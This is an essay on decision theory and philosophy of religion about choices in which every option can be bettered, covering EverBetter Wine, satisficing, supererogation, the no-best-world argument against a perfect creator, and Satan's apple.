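# The no-best-option problem: how to choose when every option can be bettered

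## Choices with no best option, and what it is rational to choose

Decision theory, the study of how to choose in light of what one wants and believes, usually starts from the advice to take the best option available. In some choices no option is best, because for every option there is a better one, but the chooser must still take something. Philosophers of religion encounter such choices when they ask which world a perfect creator would make, and decision theorists encounter them when they study endless series of offers. The problem is also relevant to artificial agents whose designers give them a goal with no upper limit.

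The philosopher John Pollock gave an example in the journal *Noûs* in 1983. Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps getting better forever (quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). When should its owner drink it? The question is hard because, as Schmidtz (1992) specifies in *Rationality within Reason*, the owner is immortal and the wine improves so fast that waiting one more day is always better, all things considered, including any impatience the owner feels.

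In this example, each option is a day on which to drink, and a later day always ranks above an earlier one. Maximizing means choosing an option when no other available option is better. The owner cannot do that, because day 101 is better than day 100, day 102 is better than day 101, and so on without end. The owner could also never drink, but that is the worst outcome of all. A choice like this, in which every available option is worse than some other, is a no-best-option case.

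A choice can have no best option even when the value of its options is limited. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes a choice that shows this. God lets you live for any finite time you name. Suppose first that a life of n years has a utility of n, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the chooser's own standard. Then utility has no ceiling. Now suppose that the same life has a utility of 1 − 1/2ⁿ instead. One year is worth 0.5, two years 0.75 and ten years about 0.999, and each further year halves the remaining distance to 1. The least upper bound of these values is 1, because no life is worth more than 1 and no smaller number is a ceiling. But no finite life reaches 1, so the chooser still has no best option.

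There can be no best option even when the range of options is limited. In *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation*, Muñoz discusses an example he credits to Blake Barley, in which a dial can be set to any real number from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 or 1 causes disaster. In between, higher settings give better results, so 0.9 is good and 0.99 is better, but there is no highest setting below 1.

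### When a best option must exist

A finite set of options always has a best one if the chooser can compare any two of them and the ranking contains no cycles. *Optimization and Beyond* (Jitendranath 2024) takes the exact result from the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose a chooser starts with any option and moves to a better one whenever there is one. Without cycles, she never returns to an option she has left, so she must eventually reach one that no other option betters.

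When there are infinitely many options, stronger conditions are needed to guarantee a best one. The usual conditions come from the extreme value theorem. If the options form a set of numbers that is bounded (it does not run off to infinity) and closed (it includes its own edges), and utility varies continuously over them (without jumps), then some option has the highest utility. The wine case is not bounded, since there is no last day. Neither version of the lifespan case is bounded, even the one in which utility stays below 1, because the theorem requires the options themselves to be bounded, not just their utilities. The dial's settings are bounded and closed, but utility drops abruptly at 1. Removing the two disastrous end points removes the jump, but the set is then no longer closed. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a wine that peaks in its tenth year has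 a best day even for an immortal.

Several other kinds of hard choice look similar. In a tie, two options are equally good and either will do, but Schmidtz points out that the owner of the wine is not indifferent between any two days. Options may also be incomparable, as a career in music and one in medicine perhaps are. Then there may be no option at least as good as all the rest, but there can still be one that no other option betters, so maximizing in the sense used here remains possible. Cycles are more similar, because if A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, then every option is worse than some other. But Muñoz notes that repeatedly trading up around a cycle leaves you with something worse than you once had, while trading up along the series of days only ever helps. The cases that follow have no cycles.

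Satisficing means choosing an option because it is good enough, although a better one is available. The economist Herbert Simon introduced it as a rule of thumb for people who cannot survey or evaluate all their options. A house hunter who sets a standard and buys the first house that meets it saves time and worry. Simon's reason for satisficing does not apply to the owner of the wine, who knows every option and exactly how it ranks.

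### Why "do the best" gives no verdict

In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, a common rule is that a person ought to do whatever she does in all the best situations open to her. Von Fintel (2012) remarks in *The best we can (expect to) get?* that talk of "the best worlds" rests on the limit assumption, the assumption that improvement ends somewhere. David Lewis formulated it in 1973, and logicians have since found that it has several versions. Parent distinguishes four in *Maximality vs. Optimality in Dyadic Deontic Logic*. They differ partly because "best" can mean "at least as good as everything" or only "not bettered by anything".

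The rule fails when there is no best option. Muñoz observes that it cannot be used even to rule out setting the dial to 0 or 1. Worse, taken literally, it implies that the person at the dial ought to set it to 0 and also ought not to, because any statement about all the best situations is trivially true when there are none. Christoph Fehige, who examined the problem in 1994, imagined a man named John who can relieve n people of starvation by saying the number n. Fehige was gloomy about the prospects for theory, writing that "When the best options are lacking, then so are flawless accounts of the lack."

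A common repair, modelled on Lewis's work on conditionals, does without best options. A person ought to do something if she does it in some option and in every option at least as good as that one. On this rule, one ought to avoid the disasters at both ends of the dial, because 0.5 and every better setting lie strictly between 0 and 1.

However, the repair creates a new difficulty in John's case. If he says "eleven", he names more than 10, and he also does so in every better option, so he ought to name more than 10. By the same reasoning, he ought to name more than 1,000, and in general, for each n, he has a duty to name a number greater than n. If he says "five thousand", he meets the duties for every n up to 4,999 and breaches the infinitely many that remain. He could have met any finite collection of these duties together by exceeding the largest n in it, but he could not have met them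 all, because no number is greater than every number.

One can accept this and say that John is bound to fail in some duty. Or one can suspect that "name more than n" only expresses the comparison that naming more than n is better than naming n, and was never a duty. The disagreement about what it is rational to choose largely follows this split.

### Three answers

Roy Sorensen holds that when there is no best option, every choice is irrational. Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing* reports this view and illustrates the problem with a genie who grants any degree of well-being one asks for. One reason to accept this view is that most people agree it is irrational to knowingly take the worse of two things for no reason when the better one is just as easy to get. Someone who asks the genie for 1,000 units of well-being could have had 1,001 with no more effort. Refusing to answer doesn't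 help, because it brings nothing. On this view, the person faces a rational dilemma, a choice in which every option, including refusing to choose, is irrational.

Judging every choice irrational doesn't help the customer choose. On this view, a customer who asks for one unit and a customer who asks for a billion are both irrational, yet the second has plainly done better. Sorensen's side can reply that irrationality comes in degrees. But then only the degrees can guide her, and calling every choice irrational adds nothing she could act on. It is also hard to say what she did wrong, because irrationality is normally a fault that a better reasoner would have avoided, and no reasoner could avoid this one.

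Arntzenius and colleagues argue that when there is no best option, the question "What should I do?" has no single answer. They think we can only rank the choices: asking for one year of life is better than asking for none, and asking for two is better than asking for one. They do allow a vague guideline when utility has a least upper bound, which is to pick a large number, since that gets you very close to the bound. If n years of life are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, for example, asking for twenty years leaves less than a millionth to gain. When utility grows in proportion to the years, they think even this guideline is unavailable unless one stipulates an arbitrary threshold.

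In both lifespan cases, the options have exactly the same ranking, with more years always better. Anyone who looks only at the order of the options must therefore treat the two cases alike. The guideline works in one case and not in the other because it depends on how much better each option is, which a ranking alone does not show.

A practical person may object that a ranking of choices merely repeats the ranking of outcomes she already had. That seems right, though there may be nothing more to know. Arntzenius and colleagues also ask what would cause anyone to request one lifespan rather than another. They compare the puzzle to Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and still goes to one of them. The comparison explains how a choice can come about, but it is less helpful on whether the choice is a good one, since the ass loses nothing by picking either bale,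 while a person who picks a lifespan could always have picked a better one.

Arntzenius and colleagues consider ruling out such cases by banning infinitely many options or unbounded utility, but call this a "craven line of retreat". Bounding utility would not restore a best option anyway, as the second lifespan shows. Pollock later found a similar problem in everyday planning. His *Against Optimality* describes an office robot that must deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering to the first office is the better plan until one compares it with delivering to the second and then recharging the battery. That plan is in turn worse than delivering to the first office and then recharging. A planner can nearly always add a step that serves some unrelated goal, so a better competing plan nearly always exists. Pollock concluded that an agent in a complex environment should not test its plans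 by whether they are optimal.

The remaining answer, the permissive one, is that a good enough choice is rational. Tucker lists Pollock, Schmidtz and Bruce Langtry among its supporters. He also lists Michael Slote's book *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), which fits with Slote's Tanner lectures, *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, where he rejects the idea that rationality requires people to do the best they can for themselves.

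Schmidtz gives the fullest argument. A sensible immortal, he suggests, might resolve to drink the wine by the end of the year and then settle on New Year's Eve as the obvious date. Although the immortal cannot justify choosing that day over the next one, he can justify picking some day, because the only alternative is to remain undecided forever. Schmidtz distinguishes between a narrow perspective, from which one compares days, and a broad one, from which one looks at one's life as a whole. From the broad perspective, it is best to settle the matter and get on with other things, even though no day looks best from the narrow one.

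The argument shows that the owner should stop somewhere, but not where. Drinking the wine tomorrow meets the need to pick a day just as well as drinking it on New Year's Eve. If drinking tomorrow is a poor choice and drinking in fifty years a good one, something beyond the need to pick has to explain the difference. Choosing New Year's Eve is also hard to reconcile with Schmidtz's own standard. He holds that a choice is rational only if the chooser did not recognize clearly better reasons for one of the alternatives, and the owner can see that New Year's Day is better.

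### Where to draw the line

The natural supplement is a threshold at or above which an option counts as good enough. For any threshold, one can ask why it is not higher. If 1,000 units of well-being are enough, a threshold of 2,000 would admit only options that are better still, and raising the threshold has no drawback. Choosing a threshold is therefore itself a no-best-option case. Jitendranath treats this as a familiar point and says without qualification that there is no non-arbitrary way to specify the threshold.

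Critics of satisficing have a related complaint about ordinary choices. Schmidtz imagines a house seller who receives two satisfactory offers at the same moment, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000. The seller cannot justify taking the lower offer by calling it satisfactory, since the higher one is satisfactory too. Tenenbaum's *Acting and satisficing* turns this kind of example into a dilemma. A general permission to take whatever is good enough is implausible, because it would let the seller take the lower offer. A permission restricted to special circumstances, such as when waiting for further bids causes anxiety, is plausible, but a maximizer can endorse it too, since peace of mind is one more thing to maximize.

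Less of this applies to the wine than one might expect. The seller with two offers can meet the critic's demand by taking the higher one, but the owner of the wine cannot meet it on any day, so failing to meet it can hardly count against one day in particular. Tenenbaum himself defends satisficing on roughly these grounds for long projects with vague aims, such as running a marathon at some point in one's life, where he thinks maximizing is impossible.

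The arbitrary threshold is a harder problem, and its severity depends on the stakes. If a life of n years is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, a chooser can decide how small a loss she is prepared to ignore and work out the number of years from that. Some arbitrariness remains, but only over differences that are tiny by her own standard. If the life is worth n, there is no limit to what she forgoes, whatever number she names. A threshold would have to come from outside the set of options, perhaps from what a person needs or has learned to expect. But Schmidtz observes that people's sense of what is good enough tends to rise with their expectations, and someone who can have any finite lifespan has no obvious level at which to stop expecting more. In the unbounded case, the permissive answer can therefore support the claim that it is rational to stop, but it gives little basis for criticizing someone who stops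 early. Arntzenius and colleagues' ranking at least places that person below those who held out for longer.

### Is stopping short a form of satisficing?

Even if it is rational here to choose a good enough option, the reason may not be that it is good enough. Tucker imagines Suzy, who does not care about getting as much of the good as she can. She aims at a certain amount for its own sake and takes an option because it provides that amount. Mary wants as much as possible and takes less only because of a countervailing consideration, such as that the better option would violate someone's rights. Tucker calls only Suzy's choice "satisficing", a stricter usage than the one above, and calls Mary a motivated submaximizer.

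He groups cases with no best option with Mary's, along with cases involving special ties to one's family, incommensurable goods and moral constraints. A person can aim at as much well-being as she can get, he argues, and still have to accept some finite amount from the genie. The lack of a best option gives her no reason to want only that amount for its own sake. If the wine turned to vinegar after day 1,000, Mary would wait until that day, because there would now be a best day to drink it, while Suzy may well drink it on New Year's Eve as before.

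The classification is persuasive about motives but less so about reasons. When Mary respects someone's rights, she can say what choosing the better option would have sacrificed, but when she drinks the wine on day 500, she cannot name anything she would have lost by waiting until day 501. Only the policy of always waiting is ruinous, and waiting one more day does not commit her to it. So if the lack of a best option is a countervailing consideration, it is an odd one, because it counts against waiting forever but not against waiting any particular extra day.

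Tucker's distinction implies that cases like the wine do not justify satisficing in ordinary life, where there usually is a best option and the question is whether one may pass it over. Tucker is sympathetic to satisficing in his strict sense, but he thinks there are currently no good arguments for or against it.

### Acts beyond duty when there is no least one

A choice can also have no worst acceptable option, which causes problems for the idea of supererogation, the philosophers' term for good acts beyond the call of duty. Muñoz describes a second dial that can be set to any number above 0, up to and including 1. If you set it to x, you suffer x days of serious pain, and a stranger escapes 2x days of even worse pain. The best setting for the stranger is 1. But every setting is permissible, and below each one is another that is less generous and still permissible.

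Philosophers commonly define a supererogatory act as either a permissible act that is better than some permissible alternative or a permissible act that goes beyond the moral minimum. With finitely many options, the two definitions normally agree. On Ingrid's dial, they give opposite answers for every setting. Every setting is supererogatory under the first definition, because it is better than some lower one, but none is under the second, because there is no minimum to exceed. Muñoz thinks that every setting is supererogatory, and accepts a paradoxical consequence of this view, which is that someone who turns the dial down to 0.00000001 out of selfishness still goes beyond the call of duty.

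However, the comparison with alternatives fails in other cases. Suppose 26 charities form a cycle in which each is better than the next and the last is better than the first. The comparison then makes every donation supererogatory, but Muñoz judges that none is. He therefore tentatively proposes a stricter test. The act must be permissible, be better than some permissible alternative, and compare at least as well as that alternative does with every other option.

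In *Can a single account of supererogation handle both finite and infinite cases?*, Holly Smith (2023) accepts the verdict on Ingrid's dial but does not accept Muñoz's new definition as a complete account. She holds that a complete account must also determine which of two acts is more supererogatory, even when different people perform them. For example, a soldier who dies to save a comrade does something more supererogatory than a soldier who loses an arm to save one. Smith's own formula adds the agent's sacrifice to the good the act does, measuring both from the least that the agent could permissibly have done. That works for a man with five ten-dollar bills in his wallet, who can permissibly give nothing. Ingrid's dial has no least permissible setting, so the formula cannot compare any two settings, even 0.1 and 0.9. Muñoz's definition classifies each setting correctly, but Smith argues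 that it cannot compare the acts of different agents, whether their options are finite or infinite. She concludes that philosophers may have to settle for separate definitions of supererogation for finite and infinite choices.

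## The no-best-world argument against a perfect creator

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held in his *Theodicy* (1710) that God, being perfectly wise and good, must have created the best of all possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and to create one is to make it actual. *This world, ‘Adams worlds’, and the best of all possible worlds* (Grover 2003) quotes Leibniz's reasoning that a lesser good is a kind of evil if it shuts out a greater one, and that God's actions would contain "something to correct" if he could have done better. Leibniz added that if no world were best, God would not have created any.

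Grover finds this unpersuasive, because a creator who made nothing would also have left room for improvement, since some good world is better than none. Immanuel Kant argued similarly for Leibniz's conclusion in his lectures on theology. He reasoned that if a better world were possible, a will that chose it would be better than God's, and a being with that will would be better than God, which is a contradiction. Leibniz and Kant took God's perfection as given and inferred that this world is the best, whereas recent critics of theism assume that no world is best and infer that no creator is perfect.

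### A lesser world that wrongs nobody

Adams (1972) challenged Leibniz on two separate grounds, one of which is that there may be no best world. The usual argument is that one can always add something good. In *No best world*, Leftow (2005) gives the example that adding one more contented cow, with enough space and fodder, makes any world better. The argument fails for anyone who ranks worlds by average happiness. It does not require value to be unlimited, since each extra cow could add half as much value as the one before.

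Adams's other ground applies even if there is a best world. He asks who could complain if God created a lesser one. The creatures of the best world could not, because they would never exist, and Adams argues that God has no obligation to merely possible creatures to bring them into existence. The creatures of the lesser world would have no complaint either if it met three conditions, which Kraay (2013), in *Can God Satisfice?*, sets out:

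- None of its creatures would exist in the best possible world.
- None has a life so miserable that it would have been better for that creature never to have existed.
- None would have been happier overall in some other world where it could have existed.

Adams also denies that choosing such a world must reveal a flaw in God's character. The choice could express grace, which he defines as a disposition to love that does not depend on the merit of the person loved. He compares God to a man who does nothing wrong by breeding goldfish, although he could have bred cats or dogs, which are more excellent animals.

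This is a good answer to a charge of wrongdoing, but a weaker answer to the claim that another creator could be better, because a person who wrongs nobody may still be less admirable than someone who does more.

### From a better world to a better creator

The philosopher William Rowe pressed that comparison, first in 1993 and then at length in *Can God Be Free?* (2004). Kraay, Chantler and Lougheed report in *God and Possible Worlds* that Rowe explicitly cleared God of blame for failing to create a best world when there is none. But theists traditionally hold that God is unsurpassable, meaning that no possible being could be better. Rowe's principle is that if an omniscient being creates a world when it could have created a better one, then there could be a morally better being. When there is no best world, the principle applies to every omniscient creator, whatever world it creates.

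As Leftow reconstructs Rowe's reasoning, the worlds a creator is willing to accept show how good that creator is. If one creator accepts a certain world, another could have higher standards, reject that world and create a better one. Those higher standards would make the second creator the better being.

Kraay (2010), in *The Problem of No Best World*, divides Rowe's principle into two steps and presents the argument as a set of four propositions that cannot all be true:

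1. **No best world.** For every world that God has the power to create, there is a better one that God has the power to create instead.
2. **Better product, better action.** If the product of a world-creating action could have been better, then, other things being equal, the action could have been morally or rationally better.
3. **Better action, better agent.** If the action could have been better, then, other things being equal, the agent could have been better.
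4. **Possible perfection.** There could be a being who is essentially unsurpassable in power, knowledge, goodness and rationality.

Suppose a perfect being creates a world. It could have created a better one, so its action could have been better, and so it could have been better itself. But a perfect being could not have been better, so at least one of the four propositions is false. Rowe and other critics of theism reject the fourth.

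The argument differs from the problem of evil because it has no premise about suffering. Kraay observes that one could still make it if evil were impossible. It also has a stronger conclusion, that a perfect creator is impossible rather than merely improbable.

A theist could follow Leibniz and reject the first proposition, but would then have to defend this world, despite its horrors, as the best possible. She would also struggle to explain how God was free to create any other world. Kraay (2005), in *Theistic Replies to the A Priori Argument for Atheism*, suggests a more modest idea of perfection, on which some possible being would surpass God but no actual being does. He concedes elsewhere that most traditional believers would find this inadequate. A theist could also reply that she is more confident that a perfect being is possible than that the second and third propositions are true.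 Kraay considers this reply legitimate if she can give reasons for her confidence, and he is unpersuaded by the direct case Rowe makes for his own principle. Most defenders of theism, however, attack the second or third proposition.

### Does a better world need a better creator?

Bruce Langtry argued in 1996 that creating something better need not be a better action. He reasoned that an omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly good being cannot act better than it does, so if two worlds are both good enough, it would not act better by creating the better one. Kraay replies that this begs the question because it assumes that such a being is possible, which the critics deny.

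Langtry's 2008 book contains an argument that avoids the charge and applies to any agent, human or divine, who must choose from an endless series of ever better outcomes. A correct moral theory should include advice to select some good outcome, so it should not also include advice against each one. From this Langtry infers that the theory should not imply that selecting a different outcome would always have been morally better. This last inference is doubtful, because an agent must be able to follow a theory's advice but does not have to follow its comparisons. Arntzenius and colleagues rank requests for different numbers of years of life without advising anyone on how many to request, and a moral theory could likewise rank acts of creation without forbidding any of them.

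Leftow attacks the same step by appealing to free will. Suppose God creates people whose choices he does not determine, and they behave badly. The world is then worse than it might have been, although God could not have acted better. Kraay answers that what people freely do is not part of God's product, because God and his creatures jointly determine which world is actual. God is responsible only for what he makes, including the fact that there are free creatures. This seems right, and it still looks as if God could always improve his own share, since nobody's free choice prevents him from adding another animal.

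Another of Leftow's arguments does bear on God's share. Two worlds without sentient creatures could differ only in that one has an extra grain of sand on a beach. If grains of sand are good, the world with the extra grain is very slightly better, but its creator has been generous to nobody. So a better product does not always imply a morally better action. An extra cow is harder to dismiss, because the cow enjoys its life.

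William Hasker's objection is best read as an attack on the inference from a better action to a better agent. He argues that failing to do the impossible is not a fault. If there is no best world, God necessarily fails to do his best, and nobody counts that against him. God also necessarily fails to do better than he does, because whatever world he creates, he could have created a better one. Hasker concludes that this second failure is not a fault either.

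Kraay replies that failing to create the best world differs from failing to create a better one. If there is no best world, creating it is not a task, whereas creating a better world than the one God created is a task God could have performed. Kierland and Swenson (2012), in *Ability-based objections to no-best-world arguments*, identify the objection's mistake more precisely. No creator can avoid making a world that is worse than some other, but a creator who makes world 777 could have made world 778 instead. They take Rowe's principle to mean that the imperfection lies in the particular choice, which the creator could have avoided, though only by making another choice with the same defect.

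They then raise a new objection. Suppose moral perfection requires a creator to refrain from any action when a better one is available. It then requires the creator not to make world 1, not to make world 2, and so on for every world. If these requirements combine into one, perfection requires the creator to make no world at all. That is impossible, because even a creator who does nothing settles which world is actual, namely one with no creatures.

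Kierland and Swenson disagree about whether this objection succeeds. Kierland thinks it fails because the requirements do not combine. He suggests that people find it natural to combine requirements only because they have ordinary cases in mind, where there is a best option. Swenson thinks the natural assumption is instead that an agent must always have some way to avoid imperfection, and that this holds with or without a best option. Their dispute has the same structure as the puzzle about John, who, for every n, ought to name a number greater than n. If Kierland is right, an all-powerful creator is bound to be imperfect, which is what Rowe needs.

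### Picking a world at random

Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1994), in *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World*, try to describe a creator, Jove, who escapes the argument. Jove is good, all-knowing and all-powerful, and he sees that for every world he could create there is a better one. He first rejects the unacceptable worlds, such as those in which some inhabitants have lives not worth living. He then numbers the acceptable worlds in order of increasing goodness, starting with 1 for the worst. Finally, he builds a device that picks a number at random, in this case 777, and produces the corresponding world.

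The Howard-Snyders see no contradiction in adding that Jove is morally unsurpassable, and they test this by comparing him with two other creators. Juno uses an identical device, which happens to pick world 999. She has brought about more good than Jove but is no better than he is, because neither of them controlled the outcome. Thor uses no device and deliberately creates world 888, which is better than Jove's world but worse than Juno's. Since Juno is no better than Jove, the quality of Thor's world cannot by itself make Thor better than Jove. His reasoning cannot make him better either. If he prefers 888 to 777 because it is better, the same reason favours 889 over 888, and if he follows it consistently he will never create anything. If he simply likes the waterfalls in world 888, his preference is a matter of taste and does not make him morally better.

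Rowe replied that Thor has higher standards than Jove. Jove must be prepared to settle for world 777, since he left it in the draw, and Thor is not. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1996), in *The Real Problem of No Best World*, ask why Thor draws the line at 888. He needs a principle that excludes the lower worlds without also excluding every higher one. One such principle is "No world with gratuitous suffering is acceptable", which seems stricter than the rule about lives not worth living. But the Howard-Snyders doubt that there are infinitely many such principles, each stricter than the last. If there are only finitely many, the Howard-Snyders can stipulate that Jove uses the strictest, and then Thor cannot have a higher standard.

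Kraay first objects that a higher threshold is always available. Someone who believes that worlds get better without end has little reason to think that standards for worlds stop getting higher. Yu (2014), in *The Creation of a Surpassable World*, adds that Jove could then never use his device, because choosing a standard would be as hard as choosing a world.

The strength of this point depends on what counts as a standard. After principles about lives worth living and gratuitous suffering, it is difficult to think of a thousandth, but quantitative standards are easy to produce, such as a minimum of a million flourishing people, or two million. The Howard-Snyders would answer that any reason for demanding a million is equally a reason for demanding two million, so no such standard is a principled place to stop. That is plausible, but it helps Jove only if his own stopping place is principled.

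The second objection grants that Jove's standard is as strict as possible. *God and the Hypothesis of No Prime Worlds* (Kraay 2006) describes a rival creator who runs Jove's device, adds one to the number it shows, and creates the world with that number. If the device shows 777, the rival creates world 778. This procedure is as random as Jove's but produces a better world whatever number comes up, and adding two would produce a better one still.

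The Howard-Snyders had considered a similar rival, Jac, who discards the lower half of the acceptable worlds before drawing. They answered that if Jac has enough reason to do this once, he has enough reason to do it again and again, and so will never create anything. The same reply could be made to adding one. But it shows only that nobody can keep improving the procedure forever. The improved procedure could still be better than the original, and the critic of theism needs to show only that it is.

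At the end of their 1994 paper, the Howard-Snyders admit that Jove does not need the device. There are many possible devices, and if he can pick one arbitrarily, he can pick a world arbitrarily too. Grover objects that Jove was no worse than Juno only because the device put the results outside their control, whereas a Jove who simply picks world 777 has complete control over the result.

Grover also introduces Freya, who is good and wise but not all-powerful. She applies Jove's standards and creates the best world within her power, which happens to be world 1,000. Freya has done her best, which Jove can never do, and her world is better than his. Grover remarks that if the story is coherent, it is unfortunate that God is omnipotent.

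### Why the draw cannot be fair

If Jove's device is meant to give every acceptable world the same chance, it also faces a mathematical difficulty, because no ordinary probability distribution makes infinitely many numbered worlds equally likely. In standard probability theory, the probabilities of separate outcomes add up even for an infinite list of outcomes, a rule known as countable additivity, and the total over all outcomes must be 1. If each world had a probability of one in a million, the first two million worlds would have a total probability of 2, which is impossible. Any other probability above zero would also make the total exceed 1 once enough worlds were counted. If each world had a probability of zero, the total would be zero. The University of Pittsburgh course notes *HPS 0628 Paradox* discuss the same failure for a lottery machine with infinitely many balls.

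One can change the rules by dropping countable additivity or allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. Yu reports that Jeremy Gwiazda used infinitesimals to defend Jove against Thor. The chance that Jove's device picks 888 or lower is infinitesimal, so Jove is almost certain to create a better world than Thor does.

But the same calculation counts against accepting any particular result. If Jove could see the number 777 before the world existed, he would know that a second draw was almost certain to beat it. He would know the same about the second number and every later one, so he would always have a reason to draw again.

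Jove could instead use unequal chances, such as 1/2 for world 1, 1/4 for world 2, 1/8 for world 3, and so on. These add up to 1, as probabilities must, but the average result is only world 2, and the chance of getting beyond world 20 is less than one in a million. Other distributions give the higher worlds a better chance, but Jove could improve on any distribution by creating the world one number above the one selected, so choosing the odds is another no-best-option case.

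### Could a perfect being settle for good enough?

In his 2013 paper, Kraay argues that Adams, Langtry and the Howard-Snyders all rely on the idea that God can satisfice. Adams and Langtry support it by analogy with human choices, and Kraay doubts that the analogy holds. Simon's reason for satisficing, limited knowledge, does not apply to God. Slote defends satisficing as a form of moderation, as when a contented person declines a second dessert. Nobody supposes that God shows moderation by creating a world when he could just as easily have created a much better one. Philosophers also disagree about whether people may satisfice in idealized cases such as EverBetter Wine.

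Kraay's last objection would stand even if they did agree. Showing that satisficing is permissible does not show that an unsurpassable being can do it. He takes an example from Slote, a fountain of youth whose rays give more life and happiness the closer one stands, although there is no closest position. Slote thinks that someone who stops some distance away need not be irrational. But he also distinguishes being rational from being ideally rational, so another person may do better by standing closer. Human beings can accept this because they do not have to be unsurpassable, but Kraay concludes that God cannot settle for "good enough", since God would then be surpassable.

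Tucker at first defended these theists without defending divine satisficing, arguing in *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)* (2016) that they need not be read as satisficers. On this proposal, God could aim at the best but accept less because of a countervailing consideration, as Mary does in Tucker's other work. Kraay responds in *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?* (2021), and notes that Tucker had agreed with him that nobody had shown divine satisficing to be coherent.

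By then Tucker had gone further, arguing in *Divine Satisficing and the Ethics of the Problem of Evil* (2020) that God can choose a merely good enough option even when there is a best one and no countervailing consideration. He also offers an account of "good enough" that he considers principled and demanding enough for God. In *Full Goodness and Divine Satisficing* (2021), a shorter version of the paper, he acknowledges that no one expects God's ethics to have this structure.

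A principled threshold would help, because Jove could use it to divide the acceptable worlds from the rest. But it would not be enough to answer Kraay. Some worlds above the threshold would still be better than others, and Tucker's God would be unsurpassable only if choosing one of the better worlds did not make a creator better.

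## Satan's apple: when each step is an improvement and the whole is a disaster

Jove chooses a world only once, but a choice with no best option can also be split into a series of smaller choices. Each of these can leave the chooser better off, even though together they ruin her.

Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate this with Satan's apple. Satan slices an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces and lets Eve take any she wants. She can take finitely many without penalty. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden, though she still gets to eat them. Eve wants above all to stay, and then to eat as much apple as possible.

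In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) makes the first slice half the apple and assigns it 1/2 a unit of utility for Eve, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, while expulsion lowers her utility by 10. The first n slices are then worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, like n years of life in the bounded lifespan case. Taking nothing is worth 0, and taking the whole apple is worth 1 − 10 = −9. Taking only the even-numbered slices is even worse. Pruss (2022), in *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, confirms to a reader that these slices alone are enough for expulsion, and they make up only a third of the apple, so they leave Eve with about −9.67.

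Satan urges Eve to think about slice 1 by itself. If she takes finitely many of the others, slice 1 gives her more apple at no risk. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she loses the Garden with or without slice 1, so she is better off having the extra apple. Taking slice 1 therefore dominates refusing it, because it is better whatever she does about the rest. The same is true of every other slice, so Eve takes them all and loses the Garden.

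The argument works only if there are infinitely many slices. Suppose there were only a million, and the penalty applied to anyone who took more than a thousand. If Eve took a thousand other slices, taking slice 1 as well would get her expelled from the Garden, so taking it would not dominate refusing it. In Satan's version, no single slice determines whether she is expelled, because adding one slice to a finite selection leaves it finite.

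### Choosing all the slices at once

Suppose first that Eve must decide all at once which slices to take. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that taking slice 1 dominates refusing it, but deny that Eve must therefore take it.

The inference is valid when there are finitely many options, which is why it is tempting. In a finite wardrobe, at least one outfit has the highest utility. If the green trousers go better than any others with every combination of shoes, socks and shirt, any such outfit must include them, since otherwise swapping them in would improve it. Anyone who ought to choose a best outfit therefore ought to wear the green trousers.

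Eve cannot use this proof, because she has no best selection. Adding a slice improves any finite selection, and taking nothing is better than any infinite one. No other proof could justify the inference either. If rationality always required the dominant option, Eve would have to take every slice, which is absurd because taking none is better. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases rationality does not require people to choose their dominant options. They give Eve the same answer as they give for lifespans, a ranking and the vague advice to choose a large finite number.

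### Choosing one slice at a time

Now suppose Satan offers the slices in order. In Meacham's version, Eve decides about slice 1 after a minute, slice 2 thirty seconds later, slice 3 fifteen seconds after that, and so on, and answers every offer within two minutes. Arntzenius and colleagues think that what she should do depends on how her present choice affects her later ones.

Eve may be able to bind herself by fixing her later choices now so that she cannot reconsider them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares this to turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. Eve could commit to taking the first million slices and no more. No plan is best, since taking a million and one would be better, but many plans are good.

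If Eve cannot bind herself, her present choice may still influence what she does later. Suppose she is confident that taking slice 1 would lead her to take all the rest and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all. She should refuse it, because she prefers no apple to the whole apple and expulsion. Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that this influence must be extremely reliable. If Eve still had an independent chance of one in ten million of accepting each later slice, she would accept infinitely many with probability 1. Binding is likewise useless if it leaves even a tiny constant chance of a lapse at each slice.

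The problem is hard when Eve is certain that her present choice has no influence on her later ones. She can then treat the later choices as fixed, and Satan's dominance argument applies to her present decision. Planning to stop after a million slices does not help. When the next slice arrives, she is free to abandon the plan and has a reason to, because one more slice makes her better off. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that in this case Eve is rationally required to take every slice, even though she will be expelled from the Garden for it.

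To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one slice and caring only about Eve's interests. Advisor 37 knows that his decision will not affect anyone else's. If the others accept finitely many slices, his slice is a harmless gain, and if they accept infinitely many, refusing it will not save her. He and every other advisor should therefore accept, and Eve is expelled even though no advisor has made a mistake.

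The story is convincing about the advisors, but one could object that Eve, unlike them, is a single person and responsible for the whole pattern of decisions. Arntzenius and colleagues reject rules of rationality that apply only to whole sequences of decisions, because people face decisions individually, at particular times. If each of Eve's decisions is rational, they see nothing left to criticize.

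They accept that an intention can matter even when it is not binding. Fred must choose between saying "0" and saying "1" infinitely many times, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects the prize, so he has no preference on any occasion, and he says "0" every time. They think he was irrational not to form an intention at the start to keep saying "1", if he could have formed one and it would have made winning more likely. Such an intention is more useful to Fred than to Eve, because he never has a reason to abandon it.

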